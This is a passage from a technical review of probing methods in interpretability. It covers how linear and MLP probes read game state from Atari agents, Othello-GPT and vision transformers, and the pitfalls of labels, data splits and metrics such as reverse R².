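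A split by episode can still leak if different episodes contain the same events. The emulator responds identically to identical actions, so a skilled agent may play nearly the same opening every time. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used a stricter split for language data, in which the words associated with the property being probed never appeared in both training and test sentences. For a game, the researcher could withhold whole rooms of Montezuma's Revenge or whole patterns of missing blocks in Breakout from the training set.

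Similar frames also make a score look more precise than it is. If the probe's successes and failures have a correlation r from one frame to the next, and the correlation fades geometrically over time, then n frames are worth about

n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.98, a test set of 10,000 frames is worth about 100. For an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is then 0.03 instead of 0.003, so a difference of 0.02 between two layers could easily be chance.

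### Rare values and constant variables

Suppose the player's character in Montezuma's Revenge carries a key in 5 per cent of the frames. A probe that always predicts "no key" has an accuracy of 0.95. Another probe correctly identifies 80 per cent of the frames with a key and wrongly predicts a key in 5 per cent of the others. Its accuracy is only about 0.94, so its recovery, as defined earlier, is −0.15, even though it is more informative than the first probe.

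Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing the share of correct answers separately for each value and then averaging the shares. It gives the first probe 0.50 and the second 0.88. Allchin reports it alongside recovery for this reason. But balanced accuracy cannot make up for a lack of examples. In a test set of 10,000 frames, 500 would show the key, but they might all come from a few episodes.

If a variable never changes, its R² is undefined because the denominator is zero. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore exclude 12 of the 32 numbers that describe each scene, because the renderer holds them fixed. The Atari benchmark drops variables that change rarely, which avoids misleadingly high scores. But a rare event such as picking up a key may matter more to the player than anything else on the screen, and the benchmark's average then doesn't show whether the representation encodes it.

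### What the labels record

The console's memory holds what the game program needs, which is not always what the screen shows. Delfosse and colleagues report, for example, that some games pack an object's orientation, its type and an offset into a single byte, that River Raid stores some positions as a grid location plus an offset, and that Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category. They judge that AtariARI supplies everything needed to play 16 of its 22 games but lacks some necessary information for the other six.

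Some of these quirks don't affect a probe's score. If every stored coordinate is 14 pixels too high, a regression absorbs the difference in its constant term, and a classifier is unaffected because the offset only renames its classes. Packing several quantities into one byte is more serious, because a classifier is right only if it identifies all of them. It could identify an object's position perfectly and still get the label wrong because it couldn't identify the orientation.

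To find out what each of the 128 bytes of memory controls, Delfosse and colleagues let people and programs play while a colour-based detector tracked the objects on the screen, then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and the bytes. They also changed individual bytes and checked what moved in the picture. This second check is more reliable because two bytes that usually change together can have different effects, which is also why editing the game is better than recording it.

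A label read from the game's memory can be correct even when the object it describes is not visible. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, objects pass behind one another, and in many games the picture freezes after the player dies while the memory still lists objects the screen no longer shows. An agent that receives only the current screen can encode a hidden object's position only through its correlation with something visible. Researchers should leave these frames out or score them separately.

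A label can also be more detailed than the picture. In the scenes that Kutluozen and colleagues drew, a number between 0 and 1 sets the direction each person faces, but the renderer draws only four directions. Even a perfect reading of the picture can only narrow the number to a quarter of its range, so R² cannot exceed 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94.

Timing causes a similar problem. Anand and colleagues combine two successive frames, keeping the brighter value of each pixel, so that flickering objects stay visible. A moving bright ball then appears in both its old and new positions. If the label gives the new position, the image doesn't show which one that is. If the ball is equally likely to be moving either way and nothing else on the screen indicates its direction, no probe can predict the exact coordinate more than half the time. This limits accuracy and F1 but hardly affects R².

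The label format also affects the score. The AtariARI probes treat the values of a coordinate as unrelated classes, so if 35,000 frames cover 160 positions evenly, each class has only about 219 examples. If a position is missing from the training frames, the classifier never learns to choose it, whereas a regression can estimate it from the positions on either side. In a test on unseen positions, the classifier could fail because of its label format, even if the network encodes those positions.

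In Asteroids, a ship that leaves the right edge of the screen reappears on the left, so positions 159 and 0 are adjacent on the screen but far apart as regression targets. The usual solution is to predict sin(2πx/160) and cos(2πx/160) instead of the position x. Kutluozen and colleagues use this method for their cyclic properties. They rescale ordered properties to between 0 and 1 and exclude unordered categories from their main results.

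The simplest velocity label is the difference between two successive positions, x_t − x_{t−1}. This label can be wrong because the agent's observations are four frames apart and the ball may bounce in between. If the ball moves right for two frames and then back for two, the label is zero although the ball never slowed down. Reading the game's memory at every frame avoids this error.

The network's input must also cover more than one frame. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, give their agents the objects' positions in the last two frames. If a probe on a network that receives only one frame still predicts the ball's direction better than chance, something else on the screen must be correlated with that direction. For instance, if the opponent's paddle drifted back to the middle whenever the ball moved away, the probe could predict the ball's direction from the paddle's position.

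## Linear decoding and linear representation

A linear probe's score can mislead about how a network represents a variable, even when the frames and labels are well chosen. The network can encode the variable in a form that no linear probe can read. A linear probe can also read a variable almost perfectly when that variable accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.

### Information that a linear probe misses

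Take two units, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The variable y is 1 when exactly one of the units is on. A linear classifier answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. To get all four cases right, it would need

w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0

for the two cases with one unit on, and

c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

for the other two. Adding the first pair of conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. As mentioned earlier, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. For the corners of a square, the two it cannot produce are this one and its opposite.

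A linear regression does even worse. Half the cases have y = 1 when a is on, and half when a is off, so a has no correlation with y. The same is true of b. The best linear prediction is 0.5 every time, and R² is 0, even though a and b together determine y completely. Adding a third unit that computes the product ab makes the regression exact, because

y = a + b − 2ab

A network can compute that product in one step, as max(0, a + b − 1). A linear probe can therefore have an R² of 0 on one layer and 1 on the next when the layers differ by only one unit.

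The result also depends on which frames are recorded. If the two units are never on together in those frames, y equals a + b, and a linear probe on the original two units predicts y perfectly.

Something similar may happen in the DIAMOND layer where Zhang's linear probe had an R² of −0.27 and the MLP probe had 0.91, although the part of that gap below zero only shows that the linear probe fitted badly.

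A small gap between linear and MLP probes is also hard to interpret. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compares the two 48 times on OpenVLA, a robot-control model. The MLP never had a significantly higher R², and the linear probe had a significantly higher one 13 times at the 95 per cent level. But an MLP can approximate any linear function, so a lower score must come from its training, for example from overfitting. These MLPs might also have missed nonlinear information that better-trained ones would find.

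### The board in Othello-GPT

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on which labels the probe is trained to predict. A clear example comes from Othello, a game in which two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

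Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, because it was trained to predict the next move from the earlier ones and received no reward for winning. It never receives the board as input. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained without any games that used one of them still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

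Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20 per cent, while an MLP probe's fell to 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the MLP probe was hardly better than the linear probe. They concluded that the model represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels. They classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate. These are the lowest error rates over all layers, in per cent:

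| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "empty" | either set | 47 | 47 |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 25.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | see below | 0.4 |

The two-unit example explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine", and let w be 1 if it is white's turn. The disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, which means that exactly one of m and w is 1:

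black = m + w − 2mw

If the network stores m and w but not their product, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, but an MLP can by computing the product. The linear probe failed because its data mixed the two players' turns. On black's turns alone, "mine" and "black" are the same, so a linear probe fitted to those turns could read the colours as accurately as it reads "mine" and "yours".

The linear probe's error rate on black and white also fits this explanation. Empty squares are easy to detect. Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to separate them from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first layer's attention step. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the 47 per cent of squares that are occupied, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The actual probe's error rate of 20.4 per cent is only slightly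 better, so it had learned little about colour.

It is less clear how much of the 99.6 per cent comes from training. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network was 34 to 37 per cent accurate, depending on the layer. But always answering "empty" would be about 53 per cent accurate, so that probe must have fitted badly and is not a useful baseline. The MLP provides better evidence that training mattered, since its error on the same labels fell from 25.4 to 1.7 per cent with training.

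*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compares the two sets of labels on a separately trained Othello model. It too finds that the board is linearly decodable with the "mine" and "yours" labels, even in a one-layer transformer.

Nanda and colleagues say the original choice of labels projected human preconceptions onto a model. In another of their examples, a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Whether this is a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance depends on which quantity the researcher considers natural. A probe score may not show which of the two the neuron encodes. If the distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear regression that predicts distance from squared distance has an R² of 0.94.

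### Othello with other rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the Othello result depends on one particular set of rules. They trained transformers of the same size on standard Othello and three variants. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Iago is standard Othello with the names of the moves scrambled. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every game.

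Some of the transformers learned two games at once, so Chawla and colleagues could compare the probe directions for both games within one network. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For standard Othello and Iago, the average similarity was about 0.03, no higher than for random directions. However, a single rotation of one set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the best possible rotation. The directions for the squares of the two boards therefore had almost the same arrangement relative to one another, but one whole set was rotated from the other. A low similarity between two probes' weight vectors does not show that the underlying representations differ in structure.

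The same study gives an example of information that becomes linearly readable partway through a network. In a transformer trained on standard Othello and NoMidFlip, linear probes estimated the probability that a sequence of moves came from each game. In layers 1 to 4, they did no better than a probe on the raw list of moves. From layer 5 onwards, their estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on average. As in DIAMOND, the early layers must already contain the information, but it may be encoded nonlinearly or spread over several positions in the sequence, while each probe reads only one position.

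Probes that were accurate on ordinary games were not always accurate on unusual ones. Some move sequences are legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank, but they are rare in DelFlank. In 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal under both sets of rules after ten moves. On such sequences, the probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67 per cent accurate, compared with about 99 per cent for the standard board. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network treats these sequences as standard Othello and that its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. That is plausible, but they fitted the DelFlank probe to ordinary DelFlank games. A probe refitted to the ambiguous sequences might show that the network still encodes the DelFlank board along other directions.

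### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often cite the Othello result as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of new papers using the phrase rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025.

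The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses has a linear direction. The survey lists several counterexamples. Two language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, others place numbers along a spiral when adding, and some recurrent networks represent positions in a sequence in concentric layers. The weak version is that some features have linear directions. The Othello board is enough to show that the weak version is true, but this version gives little reason to expect a linear direction for the next variable someone probes.

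Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. For Othello-GPT, changing only the definition of the feature changes whether the claim holds. For a Pong agent, a testable claim might be that the 256 activations in h represent the ball's height in pixels as a direction, on frames from the agent's own games.

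The survey also describes three versions of the hypothesis for a concept such as grammatical gender, where "king" and "queen" form a pair. The first requires the differences between the words in such pairs to lie in a shared subspace, the second requires that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third requires that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept. A good probe score directly supports only the second.

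### A readable variable can be a minor part of the representation

Kutluozen and colleagues ask for more than a working probe. In what they call a linear world model, the chosen variables account for most of the variation in the activations. If s̃ is the vector of state variables, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, then

h = Ws̃ + μ + ε

where μ is a constant vector and ε is everything in the activations that is not linear in the state. The residual ε is uncorrelated with s̃, and its total variance is at most σ² times ‖W‖², the variance that the state accounts for. If σ² is 0, the activations are just a linear map of the state plus a constant. A large σ² means that the state could be a small part of the representation.

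Suppose a Pong network has 256 activations, all with the same variance. Six are copies of the game's six labelled variables, rescaled to that variance. The other 250 are nonlinear combinations of the variables, such as products of positions, and are uncorrelated with the copies. A linear probe reads all six variables with an R² of 1, yet the six variables linearly account for only 6/256, or about 2 per cent, of the variance in the activations.

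A network does not need training to end up in a similar situation. Kutluozen and colleagues adapt a known result about random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters. Suppose that no feature ever exceeds K in size. Suppose also that each of k variables is smooth enough to equal a weighted average over all possible random features, using weights whose root mean square is at most R. Then

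d ≥ kK²R² / (eδ)

random features are enough to guarantee, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that some linear map predicts all k variables with a total mean squared error of at most e. The proof treats the d features as a random sample from all possible ones. The sample average differs from the full average by an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

For the six Pong variables, with K = 1, R = 2, a total error of 0.06 and a probability of 90 per cent, the bound is 4,000 features. If the variables are less smooth and R is 10, the bound is 100,000. Fewer features may be enough. The result guarantees that good weights exist, but not that a probe will find them from 35,000 frames. It therefore does not predict how well a linear probe will do on an untrained network with 256 outputs. It does show that a probe can succeed because a network has many varied features, even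 if the network has not been trained.

### Three tests beyond the probe score

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that a linear world model should pass.

The first reverses the probe. Instead of predicting the state from the activations, a linear regression predicts the activations from the state. Its score is

R²_reverse = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(s)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ(s) is the prediction from the state and h̄ is the average activation vector. In the Pong example above, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.02.

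The maximum reverse R² depends on the network. If the state has r independent variables, a linear function of them can vary along at most r dimensions of activation space. It therefore cannot explain more of the variance in the activations than the first r principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Dividing the reverse R² by the fraction of variance these components explain makes scores easier to compare between networks.

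The second test, spectral concentration, measures how closely the main directions of variation follow the state. The researcher takes the first r principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and computes the average share of each that is linear in the state. This score can be high even when those components account for a modest part of the total variance.

To test out-of-distribution transfer, the researcher fits the probe under one condition and evaluates it under another, as with the change of visual style described earlier.

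Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation with just two variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned them into an input, which a small nonlinear network then processed. Some networks kept their random weights, and others learned to report the two variables. Of the trained networks, some also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For transfer, the probe learned from points near the centre of the square and predicted points further out. With 1,024 features, the results were:

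| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | close to 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The forward probe barely distinguishes a trained network from a random one, while the reverse R² separates them clearly. The other two tests separated them well in smaller networks but less well at this width, because wide random networks come closer to passing those tests.

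Weight decay matters because reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large weights. Penalising those weights pushes the network to give the variable more variance. The variables are equally easy to read from the two trained networks, yet the networks differ by 0.21 in reverse R², so a variable's prominence depends on training details that the probe score does not reflect. The simulation is also a favourable case for a linear world model, since the networks were trained to report exactly the variables that the researchers later tested, whereas a game-playing agent is not.

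### Results on pretrained vision models

The same tests give a mixed picture for real networks. Kutluozen and colleagues applied them to six pretrained vision transformers, using the drawn scenes of people and animals described earlier. The state consisted of 12 position coordinates. For one version of DINOv3, they report these scores, along with a control on the pictures' raw pixels:

| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
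|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not reported |

The forward score of the random network depends heavily on the regression penalty. It was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The pretrained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. A researcher who kept the fixed penalty would therefore have estimated the gain from training at 0.55 instead of 0.25.

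All six transformers had a reverse R² between 0.145 and 0.235 higher than the same architecture with random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces more structure than a random network has, but much less than a linear world model requires. In the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), so its probe score was better even though the probed variables explained less of its representation.

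The pixel scores complicate the claim about pretraining. The pixels reach 0.42 of their ceiling, while the six transformers reach between 0.26 and 0.38 in the main comparison. Much of the alignment with position was therefore already in the pixels, which comparing a network only with its untrained version would not show. The random transformers lost this alignment, and the pretrained ones kept or rebuilt some of it.

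On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained networks reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceiling, and the random ones 0.07 to 0.11. But on collections of much simpler pictures, the random networks sometimes scored higher. For single shapes on a plain background, pretraining raised DINOv3's forward R² from 0.16 to 0.42 but lowered its reverse R² from 0.61 to 0.09. Position, size and colour can account for much of the pixel variation in such pictures, so an untrained network whose features stay close to the input pixels can score well on the reverse test. Many Atari games also have plain backgrounds, so an agent's high reverse R² would show little unless it was compared with the scores of an untrained network and the raw screen.

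Label encoding can also change the result. On one set of simple pictures, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower with pretraining than without it when the labels gave cyclic properties as sine and cosine pairs, but 0.08 higher when they gave every property as a single number.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a network can fail their tests while encoding a variable faithfully along a curve. In the earlier layout where a ball's positions form a circle in activation space, the activations encode only the ball's position, but the reverse R² is just 0.30 when the label is a single coordinate. It rises to 1 when the label is the sine and cosine of the angle. They therefore treat a low score as evidence against a linear world model of the chosen variables, not against other kinds of structure.

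The tests also discount variables that change the activations only slightly. For example, the small ball in Pong might account for very little of the variance in h. The policy layer can still respond strongly to the ball by using large weights, so a variable's share of the variance doesn't measure its importance to the agent.

### What a linear reader requires

A theory of why linear probes work could help researchers predict where to expect linear representations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) presents a theory based on the parts of a transformer that read activations linearly. These include the final layer, which turns activations into scores for each possible output, and the step in attention that copies information from one position to another.

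Suppose part of the network reads a feature from its input h as the weighted sum w·h. Changing h at right angles to w does not affect this sum, so everything this part receives about the feature must lie along w, whatever else h contains. This argument is correct, but it assumes that the network reads the feature linearly and does not identify which features a network reads that way.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP was about 95 per cent accurate on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations was about 20 per cent accurate. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and there the linear probe succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear output layer can solve the task without making the answer linearly decodable.

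In the Atari agent of Anand and colleagues, two linear layers take h as input, so the theory applies to their outputs. Each action's score and the value estimate must be linear in h, but the state variables need not be. For example, an early layer of a Pong agent could compute the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's and pass on only that difference. The preference for moving up over moving down would then be linear in h, but a probe might not find the ball's height at all.

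Lee and colleagues point out that two influential mathematical accounts of linear representation apply only to a network's last layer, although researchers often cite them when studying earlier layers. In Othello-GPT, the scores of the possible moves must be linear in the last layer. The board is slightly easier to read one layer earlier, and the MLP probe's error on black and white rises from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent in the last layer.

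Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features may be convenient in earlier layers because each neuron in the next layer can compute its own weighted sum of them. This would apply to convolutional networks as well as transformers, but a network can also use features that are not represented linearly. In the two-unit example, the next layer can compute the product ab from a and b, and a linear policy layer can then act on "exactly one is on".

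## Whether a skilled agent must encode the game state

An agent that wins at Pong has to get its paddle to the ball, so one might expect its network to encode where the ball is. The probe results for trained Atari agents do not bear this out. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues froze the encoders of trained PPO agents and fitted their usual probes to the 256 activations in h, using frames from the agents' own games. The mean F1 over 22 games was 0.27, while the same architecture with random weights scored 0.38. These are some of the scores, with ST-DIM's results on frames from the same agents for comparison:

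| Game | Agent's average reward | Majority | Untrained | PPO agent | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| **Mean over 22 games** | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

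The Pong agent won 21 to 0, yet the probe predicts the game state no more accurately from its features than from random ones. The PPO agents score below the untrained network in 20 games and the same as it in Asteroids. Tennis is the only game where the agent scores higher, and its features also beat the supervised network, which scores 0.61. But the Tennis agent loses on average, so this result does not show that skill is connected with encoding the game state.

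Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that they need thorough investigation with other policies and models. Their table already shows that unskilled agents account for a good part of the shortfall. The three largest drops are in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where the agents' average reward was zero or negative. An agent that never scores gets almost no signal about which screens to tell apart, and millions of updates may gradually degrade the information that the random initial weights preserved. In the 17 games with a positive average reward, the PPO agents average 0.26 and the untrained network 0.35, so a gap of 0.09 remains to be explained among agents that learned something.

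Some of the gap could also come from how the probes were fitted. Every probe started from the same learning rate, which may suit one network's activations better than another's.

### What a policy can ignore

Another explanation is that good play requires only some of the distinctions that the labels make. Treating several game states as one is called state abstraction. The loosest version merges two states whenever the same action is best in both. A stricter version also requires every action to have the same value in both states. Bisimulation, which is stricter still, merges states only if every action brings the same reward and leads to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities.

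A Pong agent can merge many game states under the loosest version. Two of the game's six labelled variables are scores, which almost never change the best move. Shifting both the ball and the paddle up by ten pixels usually doesn't change it either. Specifying whether to move up, move down or stay still takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while specifying an exact position among 160 equally likely ones takes about 7.3 bits.

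Suppose, then, that the activations contain only the difference between the two heights, f = b − p, where b is the ball's height and p is the paddle's. Let both heights have variance σ² and correlation ρ. Then

cov(b, f) = σ²(1 − ρ)

var(f) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

and the best linear prediction of the ball's height from f has

R² = cov(b, f)² / (var(b) · var(f)) = (1 − ρ)/2

R² is 0.5 if the paddle moves independently of the ball, but only 0.025 if the agent tracks the ball with a correlation of 0.95. With a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the probe's typical error in the second case is 39.5 pixels, hardly better than a constant guess. The probe therefore gets worse as the agent tracks the ball better, even though f is the quantity the agent needs for tracking.

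At the same correlation of 0.95 between the paddle's height and the ball's, a probe on the paddle-only network described earlier predicted the ball's height with an R² of 0.90. An agent cannot work out which way to move from the paddle's height alone. On a good player's frames, a probe can therefore score far higher on a representation that is useless for control than on one that is sufficient for it.

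This calculation shows only that a skilled agent's features may score badly. A network that kept both heights would play just as well and allow an R² of 1, and the reward does not penalise an agent for keeping more information than it needs. A researcher could easily test this explanation by fitting a regression for b − p to the PPO agent's features and checking whether it succeeds where the regression for b fails. Anand and colleagues' results do not include b − p as a label.

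*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) provides some evidence that Atari policies can work with few distinctions. The study trained recurrent agents on six Atari games, forced their memory and observation features through discrete codes, and extracted finite-state machines that play in their place. In one of the machines it describes, the current observation alone determined the next state and the action, so the machine did not use its memory, although the original network had one.

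### Exact positions and the choice of layer

The AtariARI probes must also predict exact byte values, which a player may not need. In an earlier example, predictions with an R² of 0.94 matched the exact pixel only about 4 per cent of the time. The Pong agent could therefore encode the ball's position fairly accurately despite an F1 of 0.09.

Testing for exact values cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained network and ST-DIM were tested the same way. ST-DIM's 0.79 in Pong shows that exact values can be recovered after compression to 256 activations. But exactness and abstraction could have a combined effect, because an agent that needs only rough positions could lose fine detail during training, and these probes measure that detail.

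A third possibility is that the probes were trained on the wrong layer. The convolutional layers below h must contain at least as much information as h, so probes on them might do better. Better results there would show that the agent's network contains the ball's position somewhere, but the policy only receives what reaches h. They also would not explain the comparison with the untrained network, since Anand and colleagues probed the same layer in both.

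In at least one other agent, the late layers match the game state better than the early ones. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) compared the activity of a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, with brain scans of people playing the same games. For Pong, they labelled every frame with the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. They then measured how much each pair of frames differed in these labels and in the network's activations, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation with the labels was 0.058 for the raw pixels, 0.53 for the network's third layer and 0.55 for its fourth, the last before the action values. The first layer closely resembled the pixels, with a correlation of 0.9.

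This result seems to contradict the PPO result, but the two are hard to compare because Cross and colleagues used a different algorithm, ran the network on frames from human play, and measured overall similarity instead of exact values. A correlation of 0.55 does not show which of the labelled variables the network encodes. The control models they list include a compressed version of the pixels, a VAE and a DQN trained on another game, but no untrained DQN, so it is also unclear how much training contributed.

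The same study gives an example of a trained agent encoding information it did not need. In the driving game Enduro, one filter in the DQN's third layer responded to the score display at the bottom of the screen, which is irrelevant to steering.

Little work has followed up directly on PPO agents in Atari. In an exploratory project, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of Pong agents that represent how well the agent is doing. Their method needs no labels. It takes each moment of a two-player game from both players' points of view and looks for a direction whose readings are equal and opposite, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the policy network, the probes found which side the ball is on and which side it is approaching, both of which also reverse with the point of view.

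A PPO policy can contain at least coarse information about the ball. Dumas and colleagues describe their project as an initial exploration and did not score their probes quantitatively. A probe might well recover which side the ball is on from an untrained network too.

### Hidden automata and the best achievable reward

In Atari, it is hard to determine how much of the game state good play requires. This is easier with Allchin's hidden automata, because a computer can calculate the best possible play exactly.

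At each step in these tasks, the agent chooses the symbol with probability c, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent's only reward is 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Its input includes whether it controls the current step and how much time remains. A fixed table δ gives the machine's next state for each state and symbol, so the agent could always compute the hidden state by keeping track of the symbols.

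Let V(q, r) be the best achievable chance of success from state q with r steps left. It is 1 or 0 when r = 0, depending on whether q is accepting, and otherwise

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

In the even-or-odd task, the agent wins if the number of ones is even. Half the time, the agent controls the last symbol and can always win. Otherwise, a coin flip decides the outcome. The best possible chance of winning is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, for episodes of any length. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this optimum, so perfect play has a normalised return of 1. Random play succeeds half the time, so its normalised return is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

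A low probe score could also mean that the network cannot represent the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained the same recurrent architecture with the true states as labels. It predicted them with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So when this architecture fails to encode the state after training on reward, the cause is what it learned.

With these measurements, Allchin separates two kinds of failure that cannot be told apart by reward alone. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but a linear probe on the trained agent has a recovery below 0.5. In a planning gap, the probe recovers the state, but the agent earns less than 0.85 of the optimum. An automaton that checks barcode digits shows a perception gap. The agent's return is 0.82 below optimal, and its probe beats the majority baseline by only 0.03. A task where the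 sequence must end in 1000 shows a planning gap. The probe beats the baseline by 0.62, but the agent earns only 0.41 of the optimum.

Skill and encoding often improved together during training. A weak algorithm, A2C, matched random play on the remainder-on-division-by-three task, and its probe accuracy was at chance. With five times as much training, its normalised return rose from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's lead over the majority baseline rose from 0.02 to 0.34. On the even-or-odd task, the extra training changed neither the return nor the probe's lead.

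PPO did better, but its success fell as the counting became harder. For remainders on division by three, it earned 0.94 of the optimum, and its probe's lead was 99 per cent as large as the lead for a reference agent trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state. For division by eleven, the figures were 0.46 and 31 per cent.

### When reward fails to teach the state

The hardest tasks are permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. This can be checked before any training. In the even-or-odd machine, for example, a one swaps the two states and a zero leaves them unchanged. The agent must account for every symbol to keep track of the state. In a machine that tracks only the last symbol, by contrast, each new symbol makes all earlier ones irrelevant.

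Allchin suggests an explanation based on how the reward reaches early decisions. In the even-or-odd task, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether the choice was good. If the agent has not yet learned to react to later symbols, the learning signal for a choice with s steps still to come is at most proportional to cˢ. With c = 0.5 and ten steps to come, that factor is about 0.001. The signal can exceed this limit if the agent does react to later symbols. Allchin presents the argument as a candidate mechanism, not a proof that learning must fail.

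To test the property on fresh tasks, Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each:

| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, poor control | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 | 103 |
| Other | 20 | 13 | 17 | 50 |

The state probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the other 50. Being a permutation automaton is therefore a warning that the probe may fail, but the probe can't be assumed to work on every other automaton. Allchin deliberately included many automata of a kind that is rare among random ones, so these proportions don't show how often the probe would fail on randomly chosen automata.

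Agents seldom did well when the state was not linearly decodable, which is the more relevant result for whether skill requires encoding. Of the 106 automata with a perception gap, only 2 had a normalised return of at least 0.85, and the median return was 0.48. Including the 26 solved automata, agents were skilled by this standard on 28, and the state was linearly decodable on 26 of them.

A small nonlinear probe left 103 of the 106 perception gaps, so most of them do not result from the probe being linear. Probing on random play left 102 and added the ten automata mentioned earlier, whose states had looked decodable only on the agents' own play. The count of skilled agents with a decodable state is therefore less certain than the count of failures, since it would fall to 16 if all ten were among the 26 solved automata.

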